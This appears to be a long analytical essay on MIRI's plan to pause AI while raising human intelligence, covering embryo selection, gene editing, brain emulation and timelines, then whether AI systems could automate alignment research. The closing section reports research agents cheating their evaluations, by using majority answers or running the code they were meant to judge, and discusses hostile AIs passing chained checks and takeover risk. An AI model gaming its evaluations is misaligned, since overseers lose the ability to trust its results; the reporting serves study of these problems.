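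This matters for the timetable. Suppose that alignment would take $L$ years at the ordinary pace, and that a halt would hold for $T$ years against hidden research at its ordinary pace. If augmentation makes alignment research $a$ times faster and hidden research $b$ times faster, alignment comes first only when

$$\frac{L}{a} < \frac{T}{b}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{L}{T}.$$

If alignment needed 60 years and the halt could last 30, alignment research would have to speed up more than twice as much as hidden research. If both sped up equally, the halt would still fail before alignment was solved, and it would fail sooner.

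Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why alignment might gain less than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments and immediately see what works, whereas the most important alignment problems appear only in AIs that nobody can safely build. A new training method can be combined with dozens of old ones, but an alignment insight usually rules something out, and a newcomer has to understand all the known dead ends before contributing much. Many fairly clever people would therefore help capabilities a lot, while alignment would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary ones. If enhancement became widely available and its early versions were weak, it would produce the fairly clever people first.

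Benson-Tilsen argues the opposite in his first essay. Someone trying to build a powerful AI can fail, learn and try again, so trial and error can substitute for thought, but someone with only one try at aligning a superintelligence needs to understand far more beforehand. He concludes that extra brainpower should favour safety. Both essays could be right, because alignment may need intelligence more than building AI does and yet use it less efficiently.

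He also borrows a "reversal test" from Bostrom. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so more intelligence probably helps. The best reply, which comes from his own second essay, is that today's level could be the safest for a reason. Laws, customs and regulators have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden increase in the number of geniuses might escape their control, just as tax evaders escape revenue offices.

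Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter AI developers would see the danger sooner and stop. Someone comfortable with exponential growth can be alarmed by the first thousand cases of an epidemic, while others wait for the hospitals to fill. But a commenter on the second essay, who assumed an IQ of 145 for the sake of argument, estimated that some 11 million people were smarter than that, a figure the commenter later cut by about half. Because almost none of them were doing anything about the risk from AI, the commenter inferred that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with choosing the right problems. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was probably his most important open question. As a comparison, he said that someone who gained an adult's strength but kept a three-year-old's self-control would be a disaster.

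A halt would make most of these harms less severe. Companies could no longer hire the augmented people for large training runs, and regulators would have more time to adapt. This supports MIRI's proposal to begin the halt first and augment humans during it.

### Whether they would seize power

A group able to build an aligned superintelligence could also use it to rule everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a reasonable fear. They expect the problem to be manageable if the group's members start out visibly kind and unselfish, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution whose rules give them good reasons to behave well.

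A critic in the online exchange questioned whether people who fear machines smarter than humans should be comfortable with humans who have IQs above 300 and an ordinary desire for status. The reply is that MIRI is proposing much smaller increases, and that kindness is already present in the human brain before enhancement, whereas an AI that behaves well may have nothing similar inside. This seems right for modest enhancement, but nobody knows whether it holds for larger increases.

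However, ordinary human motives are not always reassuring. *Life* magazine reported after von Neumann's death that in 1950 he had favoured bombing the Soviet Union immediately. He was trying to protect his country, and the world survived because others disagreed. If he had had sole charge of a superintelligence, he might not have needed to persuade anyone.

Choosing kind people is also in tension with Benson-Tilsen's view that everyone should have access, unless governments let anyone have the enhancement and select for kindness only when picking the project's members, after seeing how they behave as adults. Wide access would also leave many clever people outside the project to monitor it, and Benson-Tilsen argues that a majority with the same abilities could restrain a dangerous few. The main risk would come from the first generation. He worries that an early group might become a close community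 whose members make the same mistakes and stop checking one another, while the public trusts them too much.

### What officials could recognise

MIRI also noted in its 2024 footnote about regulators that officials should find success in enhancement easier to recognise than success in alignment. A regulator can give people a cognitive test, but nobody has a comparable test for alignment.

But MIRI wants people whose confidence is trustworthy, and the score doesn't measure that. Benson-Tilsen notes that any practical method will raise whatever scientists can easily measure, which means IQ. Officials could test confidence directly by asking augmented researchers for probabilities on hundreds of questions and waiting for the answers. That test would be useful, but as the 2022 tournament showed, accuracy on questions that resolve in a year or two may not carry over to superintelligence.

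The officials would still face the original problem when a team of augmented researchers announced that it was safe to go ahead, because perhaps no ordinary scientist could fully check the team's reasons. The officials would have to decide whether to believe these particular people instead of whether a method works. That may be easier, since societies have long experience of judging people, but it is not the clear criterion suggested in the footnote.

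### More time for ordinary researchers

Critics of MIRI's plan think humans might solve alignment without being made smarter. The commenter who compared alignment to the search for the ether cited Einstein's "miracle year" of 1905, and Newton and Darwin, who each transformed a subject that had looked stuck. The commenter wanted many more people to work on alignment from different starting assumptions, and feared that pessimism would discourage them. Another suggested a training programme of several years. Students routinely spend five or six years on a bachelor's and a master's degree, and the alignment field has hardly tried anything as long.

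Yudkowsky's refusal to give hints drew a similar complaint. One reader wrote that many twentieth-century physicists could never have discovered quantum mechanics themselves, yet did excellent work once given the foundations. Soares has himself described how Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell then condensed into a few equations. Faraday knew little mathematics and needed someone else to do this. If alignment is similar, a field of ordinary people with different talents might solve it without a genius who can do everything.

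MIRI answers that history's examples all come from subjects in which experiments kept exposing people's mistakes. Experimenters tested the predictions of Maxwell's equations. The ether theorists were wrong for decades, but their mistake killed no one. More people, more time and fresh ideas would produce more proposals, some of them perhaps correct, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's view the same people would still be unable to tell which were correct. On these premises, ordinary research is most dangerous when it seems to succeed, because a convincing mistake could end the halt.

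This is a strong argument against acting on the first solution that persuades everyone, but a weaker one against letting ordinary researchers try. They could start on the first day of a halt, and even their failures would give later researchers something to build on. MIRI's staff also disagree among themselves. In the discussion of the 2024 update, someone replying from MIRI's side said some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares.

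Insisting on augmented researchers could also lead to more deaths. Suppose that ordinary researchers would have a convincing solution after 15 years and augmented ones after 40. At today's death rate, about 1.5 billion people would die in the extra 25 years. If an aligned superintelligence could have prevented those deaths, and only the 8.3 billion people now alive are counted, the longer wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the solution really works by more than about 18 percentage points. MIRI thinks a solution found by today's researchers would very probably be wrong, so it would expect a far larger gain. Someone 90 per cent confident in the ordinary researchers' solution could gain at most 10 points by waiting, and would need to care about future generations to think the wait worthwhile.

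## How human intelligence could be raised, and by how much

Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers a step or two beyond Einstein but do not put a number on it. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen aims for many people seven standard deviations above the average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so that is an IQ of about 205. If IQ followed a normal curve that far out, roughly one person in a trillion would reach this level, and the chance that anyone now alive has reached it would be about 1 per cent. Nobody could calibrate a test for such people, so the figure only indicates how big a change he thinks is necessary.

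In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that biotechnology researchers have told them about promising near-term approaches to raising human intelligence, and that AI built for biology might speed up the work. Parents can already pay to choose among embryos, but this adds only a few IQ points.

### Polygenic scores

Choosing embryos and editing genes both depend on knowing which genetic differences matter for intelligence. Thousands do, and nearly all have tiny effects. Geneticists find them by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on cognitive tests, one position in the genome at a time. A polygenic score adds up the effects:

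$$S = \sum_i \beta_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the number of copies of variant $i$ that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and $\beta_i$ is the estimated effect of one copy.

The usual measure of a score is $r^2$, the square of its correlation with a trait, which gives the share of the variation in the trait that the score captures. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, puts this share at about 10 per cent on average.

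Some of this predictive power does not come from the effects of a child's own genes. Parents with high-scoring genes may also provide more books and better schools, and a score partly picks up those advantages. Embryos from the same couple would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the score does not help in choosing among them. *Developmental Correlates of Epigenetic and Polygenic Indices of Cognition and Educational Attainment* found that scores for education lost roughly half their power to predict cognitive ability when used to compare non-identical twins, while scores for cognition lost less. A scientist quoted in *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) warns that companies' figures will be large overestimates unless they have checked their scores within families.

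### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a score, and the parents can then implant the embryo that scores highest. Compared with a random choice, they can expect to gain

$$M_n \times 15 \times r \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}\ \text{IQ points}.$$

$M_n$ is the highest value to expect from $n$ random draws on a standard normal curve, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. The $\sqrt{1/2}$ appears because the scores of one couple's embryos have only about half the variance of scores in the whole population. For ten embryos and an $r^2$ of 0.10, the gain is

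$$1.54 \times 15 \times 0.316 \times 0.707 \approx 5\ \text{points}.$$

Published estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of $r^2$. In 2014 Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who had worked at MIRI, estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points. They assumed that a clinic could rank embryos perfectly by inherited potential, which varied between embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This corresponds to an $r^2$ of 0.5 in the formula, far above what any score has achieved.

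In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated the gain from embryo selection using a genetic score that geneticists could build at the time. The score captured 4.3 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. The researchers paired the men's genomes at random, simulated the embryos each pair might produce and picked the one with the highest score. The average gain was about 3 IQ points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five, the typical number in one round of IVF.

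In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites a study of siblings which implies that polygenic scores could capture at most about 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families. At that limit, selecting from ten embryos would add about 6 points. The scores he considered current captured 4.9 per cent. For comparison, one person's IQ results differ by 8 points on average between two tests taken a month apart.

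A commercial score has since done better. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, it had a within-family correlation of about 0.36 with results on a 13-question reasoning test, which implies a gain of 5.8 IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos. Because such a short test measures ability only roughly, the company's researchers corrected for its inaccuracy, which raised the correlation to about 0.45 and the gain to 7.3 points. The correction is standard, but it depends on an estimate of how inaccurate the test is. The company has also kept the details of the score secret, so outsiders cannot check its accuracy. Without the correction, the score explains about 13 per cent of the variation, just below Gusev's ceiling.

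| Assumption about the score | $r^2$ | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 0.043 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Gusev, current score | 0.049 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Round figure | 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Gusev, ceiling within families | 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Commercial score, corrected | 0.20 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The simulated gains in Karavani and colleagues' paper were slightly smaller than the formula's. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, based on data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that selecting among ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points, assuming a score that captured every effect of common genetic variants. In 2026, selecting among ten embryos could realistically add about 3 to 7 points, and many couples have far fewer embryos.

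Companies advertise bigger numbers. Nucleus Genomics, a New York start-up, charges about $6,000 to score up to 20 embryos and says it can find a 14-point IQ gap between them. That is the gap between the best embryo and the worst, as Komando (2026) explains in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*. The best embryo should exceed the average by about half as much, and one outside analysis put that difference at about 5 points. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change advertisements suggesting that it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ.

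These gains are averages, and individual children would vary widely around them. Karavani and colleagues considered a fairly optimistic case, in which the genetic score captures 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. The child of average parents, chosen from ten embryos, would then have an expected IQ of 106 but a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. The same team studied large families with grown children. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the best genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, even though scores for height are much more accurate than scores for IQ.

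More embryos would not help much. The formula gives only about twice the gain for 1,000 embryos as for ten, and clinics cannot produce anywhere near 1,000 from one couple.

A gain of 5 points is about a twentieth of the 105 an average child would need to reach Benson-Tilsen's target. It would matter more across a population. If a million couples each had a child who gained 5 points this way, the number of those children with IQs above 160 would rise from about 32 to about 100 on a normal curve. But by the same curve, the world already has about 260,000 people above 160. A government that wanted a few hundred more of them working on alignment could find them much sooner by searching among people already alive.

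### Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm

Selection would be far more powerful if scientists could repeat it without waiting for each generation to grow up. They would choose the best embryos, grow stem cells from them, turn these into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos, and choose again. This procedure, called iterated embryo selection, could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*.

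*New Paper*, a 2013 post on MIRI's website, says that MIRI first described this method in 2009. The post suggests that the method might be the only way, apart from brain emulation, to raise intelligence enough to change the odds of getting safe AI first. MIRI could not say at the time whether it would improve those odds.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add up to 65 IQ points and ten rounds up to 130, and that each round might take six months or less. If the genetic score used to choose embryos has an $r^2$ of 0.10, each round would add about 5 points, so gaining 105 points would take about 20 rounds, or ten years in the laboratory. Even this is probably optimistic, because the score becomes less accurate with each round. Most variants in the score only mark a stretch of DNA that contains the variant with the real effect, and each round reshuffles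 the DNA and separates some markers from the variants they mark.

Animal breeding shows how far repeated selection can go. In a study published in 2014, Canadian researchers raised chicken strains from 1957 and 2005 on the same feed. At 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms on average and the 2005 birds about 4.2. The modern birds also tend to have leg and heart problems. Chicken breeders could watch every generation grow up and stop breeding from birds that did badly. Scientists using iterated selection would see no generation grow up until the last, so they could learn about side effects only from the first children.

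The main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Japanese researchers announced in 2012 that they had bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has done this with human cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs in a different way, by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and making the eggs discard half the chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and all of those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. An EA Forum article mentions older forecasts that the first human birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells would happen in 2033 or 2036.

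Benson-Tilsen says this is hard mainly because scientists do not fully understand which pattern of chemical marks the DNA in sperm and eggs needs for healthy development, or how to produce that pattern in a laboratory cell. These marks help determine which genes are active in the embryo.

He would rather skip the embryos and put stem cells repeatedly through the kind of division that produces eggs and sperm, choosing the best result each time. He estimates that this could raise a genome's polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. Because scores capture more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, he assumes a third of this gain would carry over to IQ, adding about 50 points.

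Both parts of the calculation are uncertain. With Gusev's figure of 4.9 per cent, only 22 per cent of the increase would carry over, giving a gain of about 33 IQ points. Nobody has had a score ten standard deviations above average. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that the relationship between scores and cognitive and educational outcomes was linear out to three standard deviations, where people did one to two standard deviations better than average. To reach an IQ of 205 at Benson-Tilsen's rate, a genome would need a score about 21 standard deviations above average. The relationship might stay linear that far out, but the only evidence for it comes from scores much closer to average.

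### Editing many genes in embryos

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, using tools such as CRISPR that cut or rewrite it at chosen places. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after he had edited one gene in their embryos to try to protect them from HIV. The edits were imprecise, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

Raising intelligence would take hundreds of edits. If each added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 100 points would need 500. Suppose that each edit had a one in a thousand chance of causing serious damage elsewhere in the genome. The chance of at least one such accident would be

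$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

Editing also requires more precise knowledge than selection. Parents who choose an embryo get whole stretches of DNA, so they don't need to know which letter in a stretch has the effect. An editor changes single letters and has to know the right ones. Porneso points out that almost all the variants in the scores lie in parts of the genome with no known function, and that it is hard to establish which ones have a causal effect, even with the most advanced methods.

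The American company eGenesis reported in 2023 that it had produced pigs with 69 genetic edits, intended to make their organs safer for transplants. It edited cells in the laboratory, checked them and cloned pigs from the successfully edited ones. A similar method for humans would avoid many editing errors, but it would mean cloning people. Anomaly, a representative of the embryo-scoring company Herasight, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that large-scale editing "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells the competing method, but the current state of the technology supports his view.

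### Editing adult brains

Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The people treated could consent, and they might already be experienced alignment researchers.

Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for adult gene editing is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Adult editing would do less than embryo editing because many of the relevant genes are no longer active in a developed brain, the periods when children learn most easily have passed, and the treatment would miss many cells. Even so, a gain of 45 points would raise someone's IQ from 145 to 190, which is close to what MIRI seems to want.

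In 2025 an American medical team treated a baby with a rare liver disease by correcting a single letter of his DNA inside his body. The liver is an easy target because it absorbs the fatty particles that carry the editing tools. The brain has a barrier that keeps most such particles out. To raise an adult's intelligence, the tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons and make hundreds of changes in each. Mistakes would be permanent because adults replace very few neurons.

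Of the biological methods, this one would best fit MIRI's timetable. It also has the least evidence for its expected gain, because geneticists calculate scores from people who have carried their variants since conception. Their studies cannot show what happens when someone acquires the same variants at 40.

### Brain-computer interfaces

The American company Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes and lets paralysed people control a computer by thinking about moving. This restores a lost ability but does not make anyone better at reasoning.

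Connecting a brain to a more powerful computer would not obviously help with reasoning either. Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody knows how to write a program whose output the brain could use for thinking. He is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons already organise themselves around useful signals. About half of the human brain is long fibres that link its regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents, which suggests that communication between distant regions matters for intelligence. Electrodes in several regions could add faster links between them.

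He guesses that this would need more than a million connections to have a major effect, while current implants have fewer than 10,000. Electrodes also tend to kill nearby neurons, so using a hundred or a thousand times as many could do more harm than good. Linking two people's brains might need fewer connections, but he is unsure it would make either person much better at solving hard problems. His overview gives no estimate in IQ points for any of these ideas. It also covers transplanting more than 100 million lab-grown neurons into a brain, about 0.1 per cent of the number it already has, and drugs that might restore a child's capacity to learn. Neither has gone beyond speculation as a way of raising intelligence.

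### Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, would require a complete map of a person's neurons and their connections, a good account of how each kind of neuron behaves, and a computer fast enough to run the model.

Mapping has made quick progress since 2020:

| Brain or sample | Year of publication | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons |
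| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 2023 | About 3,000 neurons |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | About 140,000 neurons, more than 50 million connections |
| Human cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2024 | About 57,000 cells, 150 million connections |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2025 | About 200,000 cells, 500 million connections |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as an adult fruit fly's. The human sample was about a millionth of a whole brain, and imaging it produced 1.4 million gigabytes of images. Imaging a whole brain at the same detail would produce more than a million times as much.

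Mapping a brain's wiring is only the first step towards simulating it. Biologists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram since 1986, but nearly forty years of work had not produced a simulation that did everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but it does not directly show how strongly each connection acts, how it changes with learning, or how the chemicals that drift between neurons alter their behaviour.

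Simulations of the fruit fly have done better than this might suggest. In 2024 a team published a model of the whole adult fly brain that treated every neuron as the same simple electrical unit. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. The wiring alone evidently determines a good deal of simple behaviour. But the model did not learn, and alignment research consists largely of learning.

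According to Benson-Tilsen, scientists understand some of what happens in a human neuron within a second, but very little about the processes that take longer than five seconds, which thinking depends on. Researchers would also find it hard to test parts of a brain emulation separately, because they would have nothing to compare each part with. He considers emulation harder, more speculative and riskier than methods that begin with a normal human brain.

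An emulation project would need enough computing power to fall under MIRI's halt. In a 2008 report, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg estimated that emulating a human brain would take about $10^{18}$ FLOP a second if a simple model of each neuron was enough, and $10^{22}$ if the model had to include the neuron's detailed electrical behaviour. At $10^{15}$ FLOP a second per chip, that is between a thousand and ten million H100s. The draft agreement lets nobody keep more than 16 H100s outside inspected sites.

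Inspectors would have good reason to watch such a project closely. Benson-Tilsen warns that even partial success could be a major advance towards dangerous AI, because a working model of thought would not be limited by the size of a skull, and developers could copy it, speed it up and modify it. He also worries that the model might not keep the original person's values. The deeper parts of the brain, which matter most for values, vary more in structure than the cortex and would be harder to model accurately.

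An accurate emulation would also be no wiser than the person it copied. Running a researcher's emulated brain at ten times normal speed would fit thirty years of work into three, but MIRI wants better judgement, which emulation would provide only if scientists also found a way to improve the copy.

### Side effects

A child bears the consequences of any mistake in embryo selection or editing, and cannot consent to the procedure. Benson-Tilsen accepts this and replies that the same methods could also make children unusually healthy and mentally stable. Parents already make many choices for a child without consent, but they have never given one a genome unlike any that has existed.

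Carmi Lab notes that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ overlap with the risk of anorexia and autism. The company researchers who tested the commercial score on American children found no such link with autistic traits. A small link would scarcely matter for a single choice among embryos, but could become serious at the gains MIRI has in mind. For example, if a condition affects 2 per cent of people and each standard deviation on the IQ score raises the underlying risk by a twentieth of a standard deviation, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the rate to 2.3 per cent. A gain of 20 standard deviations on the score would raise it to about 15 per cent.

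Gusev gives another reason for caution. Some studies have found that variants which seem to raise a child's IQ when inherited are associated with lower IQ when the parents carry them but the child does not. One analysis of British data found a correlation of −0.59 between the two effects. Statistical bias probably explains part of this, but geneticists cannot yet explain all of it, and it would be worth understanding before changing hundreds of variants at once.

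The scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the studies behind them were of people with that ancestry. A programme shared between the United States and China would therefore start with scores that work better for the American population than for the Chinese one.

### The law and the ethical objections

American law allows clinics to score embryos for IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that scoring embryos even for disease was not ready for clinical use (ASRM 2025). Its ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), treats the selection of non-medical traits as outside reproductive medicine. Companies do not have to follow either document. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has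 approved.

In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the rules of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials that would do this. In most of the countries reviewed, a government that followed MIRI's whole plan would therefore have to legalise this use of embryo editing as well as halt superintelligence development.

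Opposition to screening comes from several political directions. Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, object that it stigmatises disability and erodes unconditional love. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that the companies pressure parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. The history of eugenics, which led to forced sterilisation and mass murder in the twentieth century, is behind all these objections.

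Companies that sell scores reply that their business differs from eugenics because parents choose freely and for their own children. MIRI can't make this argument as easily, because a programme to raise alignment researchers would create children partly to do a particular job and would tell them that humanity's survival depended on it. Governments could reduce the pressure by recruiting them only as adults, but would then need many more children. If one in twenty chose the work, a team of 1,000 would require 20,000 births. Adult gene editing avoids the problem, since the patients would already have chosen their careers.

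No existing law settles whether an emulation of a human brain is a person. If it thought and felt as the original did, it presumably would be, and researchers who paused, copied or altered it would be doing so to a person.

### The calendar

A child conceived in early 2030 would turn 25 in 2055. Some brilliant people do important work earlier, but Einstein was 26 when he published special relativity.

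The table assumes that a halt begins in 2027, that children start work at 25 and that alignment then takes 15 years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment to take years or decades. The date when each method becomes available is a guess, and probably early for every method except embryo selection. For repeated selection, the table allows ten years of laboratory rounds after the first birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm, which it assumes happens in 2036. The last column uses the earlier calculation about home computers to show how slowly AI methods would have to improve for the halt to last without monitoring those computers.

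| Method | Plausible gain in IQ points | First use | Researchers ready | Alignment solved | Length of halt | Tolerable yearly improvement in AI methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos | 3 to 7 | 2030 | 2055 | 2070 | 43 years | 9 to 13% |
| Repeated selection | 30 to 100 | 2046 | 2071 | 2086 | 59 years | 7 to 9% |
| Editing many genes in embryos | 30 to 100 | 2040 | 2065 | 2080 | 53 years | 8 to 10% |
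| Editing adult brains | Up to 30 to 45 | 2040 | 2040 | 2055 | 28 years | 15 to 20% |

Interfaces and emulation are missing because no evidence supports a date for either. Before any halt, methods were improving about threefold a year.

The table may overstate how long augmentation would take, because work by ordinary researchers in the meantime might shorten the last 15 years to five. The halt would still last about 33 years with the weakest method and about 49 with repeated selection. Childhood accounts for 25 years in both cases, and no amount of money or intelligence would shorten it much.

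Editing genes in adults' brain cells would avoid the wait for children to grow up. It is also the method that would benefit most from a large research budget, since doctors already want to overcome the same obstacles. If they could edit brain cells safely, they would treat Huntington's disease this way long before anyone used the technique to raise intelligence. If getting the editing tools into brain cells proves too hard, governments that want exceptional researchers by 2055 will have to begin with the children of 2030, using a method that adds about 5 IQ points.

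## Whether AI systems could do the work instead

Most of the biological timetables include 25 years for children to grow up. An AI system that does research doesn't need that time, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. The leading AI companies, and many of MIRI's critics, therefore want AI systems to do much of the research needed to align their more capable successors. If this worked quickly, a halt could be short or begin later, or might not be needed at all.

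### The case for automating the research

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023. It set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike moved to Anthropic, which has a similar aim. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans, the company might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

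Carlsmith makes the most careful argument for this route in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He borrows Leike's idea of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because people who knew how to align a superintelligence could apply the same knowledge to something weaker. If human researchers could solve the whole problem alone, they could also build the MVP and finish much sooner with its help. They might still be able to build the MVP even if they could not solve the whole problem alone.

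This is a good argument that the route exists if any route does, but it doesn't show that trying it is safe. Researchers who fail to solve alignment by themselves usually know it, but those who build a faulty MVP might not realize it's faulty, and would then rely on its work.

The plan would normally run in a chain. People check that the first AI is not plotting against them, that AI helps them check a slightly more capable one, and so on up to superintelligence. Small steps make each check easier, but the errors add up. If each check had a 2 per cent chance of passing an AI that was secretly hostile, a chain of 20 would go wrong with a probability of

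$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and objected to its confidence. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent, and said that a risk anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent supports a different strategy, in which people do many things that each help a little. In an online exchange after the review, he asked how anyone could be sure that alignment work would fall short even with help from AIs at about human level and extra time gained by controlling those AIs or making deals with them. A commenter replied by asking how anyone could be sure the work would be enough.

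The commenter's version of the question is better for a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence, but MacAskill's is better for judging whether MIRI's halt is the only thing worth doing, which is the claim he was mainly disputing. He is not against slowing down, and wants governments to be able to do it.

Relying on AIs to do the work requires a period in which they can help a great deal but cannot yet defeat humanity. It also requires people who can tell good research from bad, AIs that are really trying to help, and developers who wait for the results before going further. Carlsmith's view on waiting is closer to MIRI's than to the companies'. He calls restraint in building more capable AI extremely important, though he doubts that a long global pause is achievable and thinks it unwise to depend on one.

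### What AI researchers have done so far

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 tested the idea directly. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described a trial on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the answers of a less capable one. The weak "teacher" stands in for humans and the strong "student" for a superintelligence. The score measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

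$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher}}.$$

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and results, and reached 0.97. The copies' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour for each copy.

The methods did less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice the human result. The second best worked on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When Anthropic's staff tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea in a simple way, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale, but better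 evidence that a high score on a small problem may not carry over to a large one.

The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and told the student to ignore its teacher and choose that answer. Another ran the computer code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. People caught both. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from ideas to evaluations that agents can optimise for without cheating.

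In the broader August experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying hidden instructions. Teams of five agents read the literature, then proposed and tested training methods, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each attempt. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

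The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. They also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven faults the humans tackled, the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

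The comparison overstates the AIs' advantage, because the humans could not improve their ideas after seeing results, whereas each team of agents had roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average and the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent, but Anthropic reports that Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Picking the best of 150 noisy results also inflates the winner's score. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. The unseen tests correct for much of this inflation.

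The last part of the August experiment came closest to the companies' plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested about 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, using about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 per cent of the gap in the released Opus 4.8.

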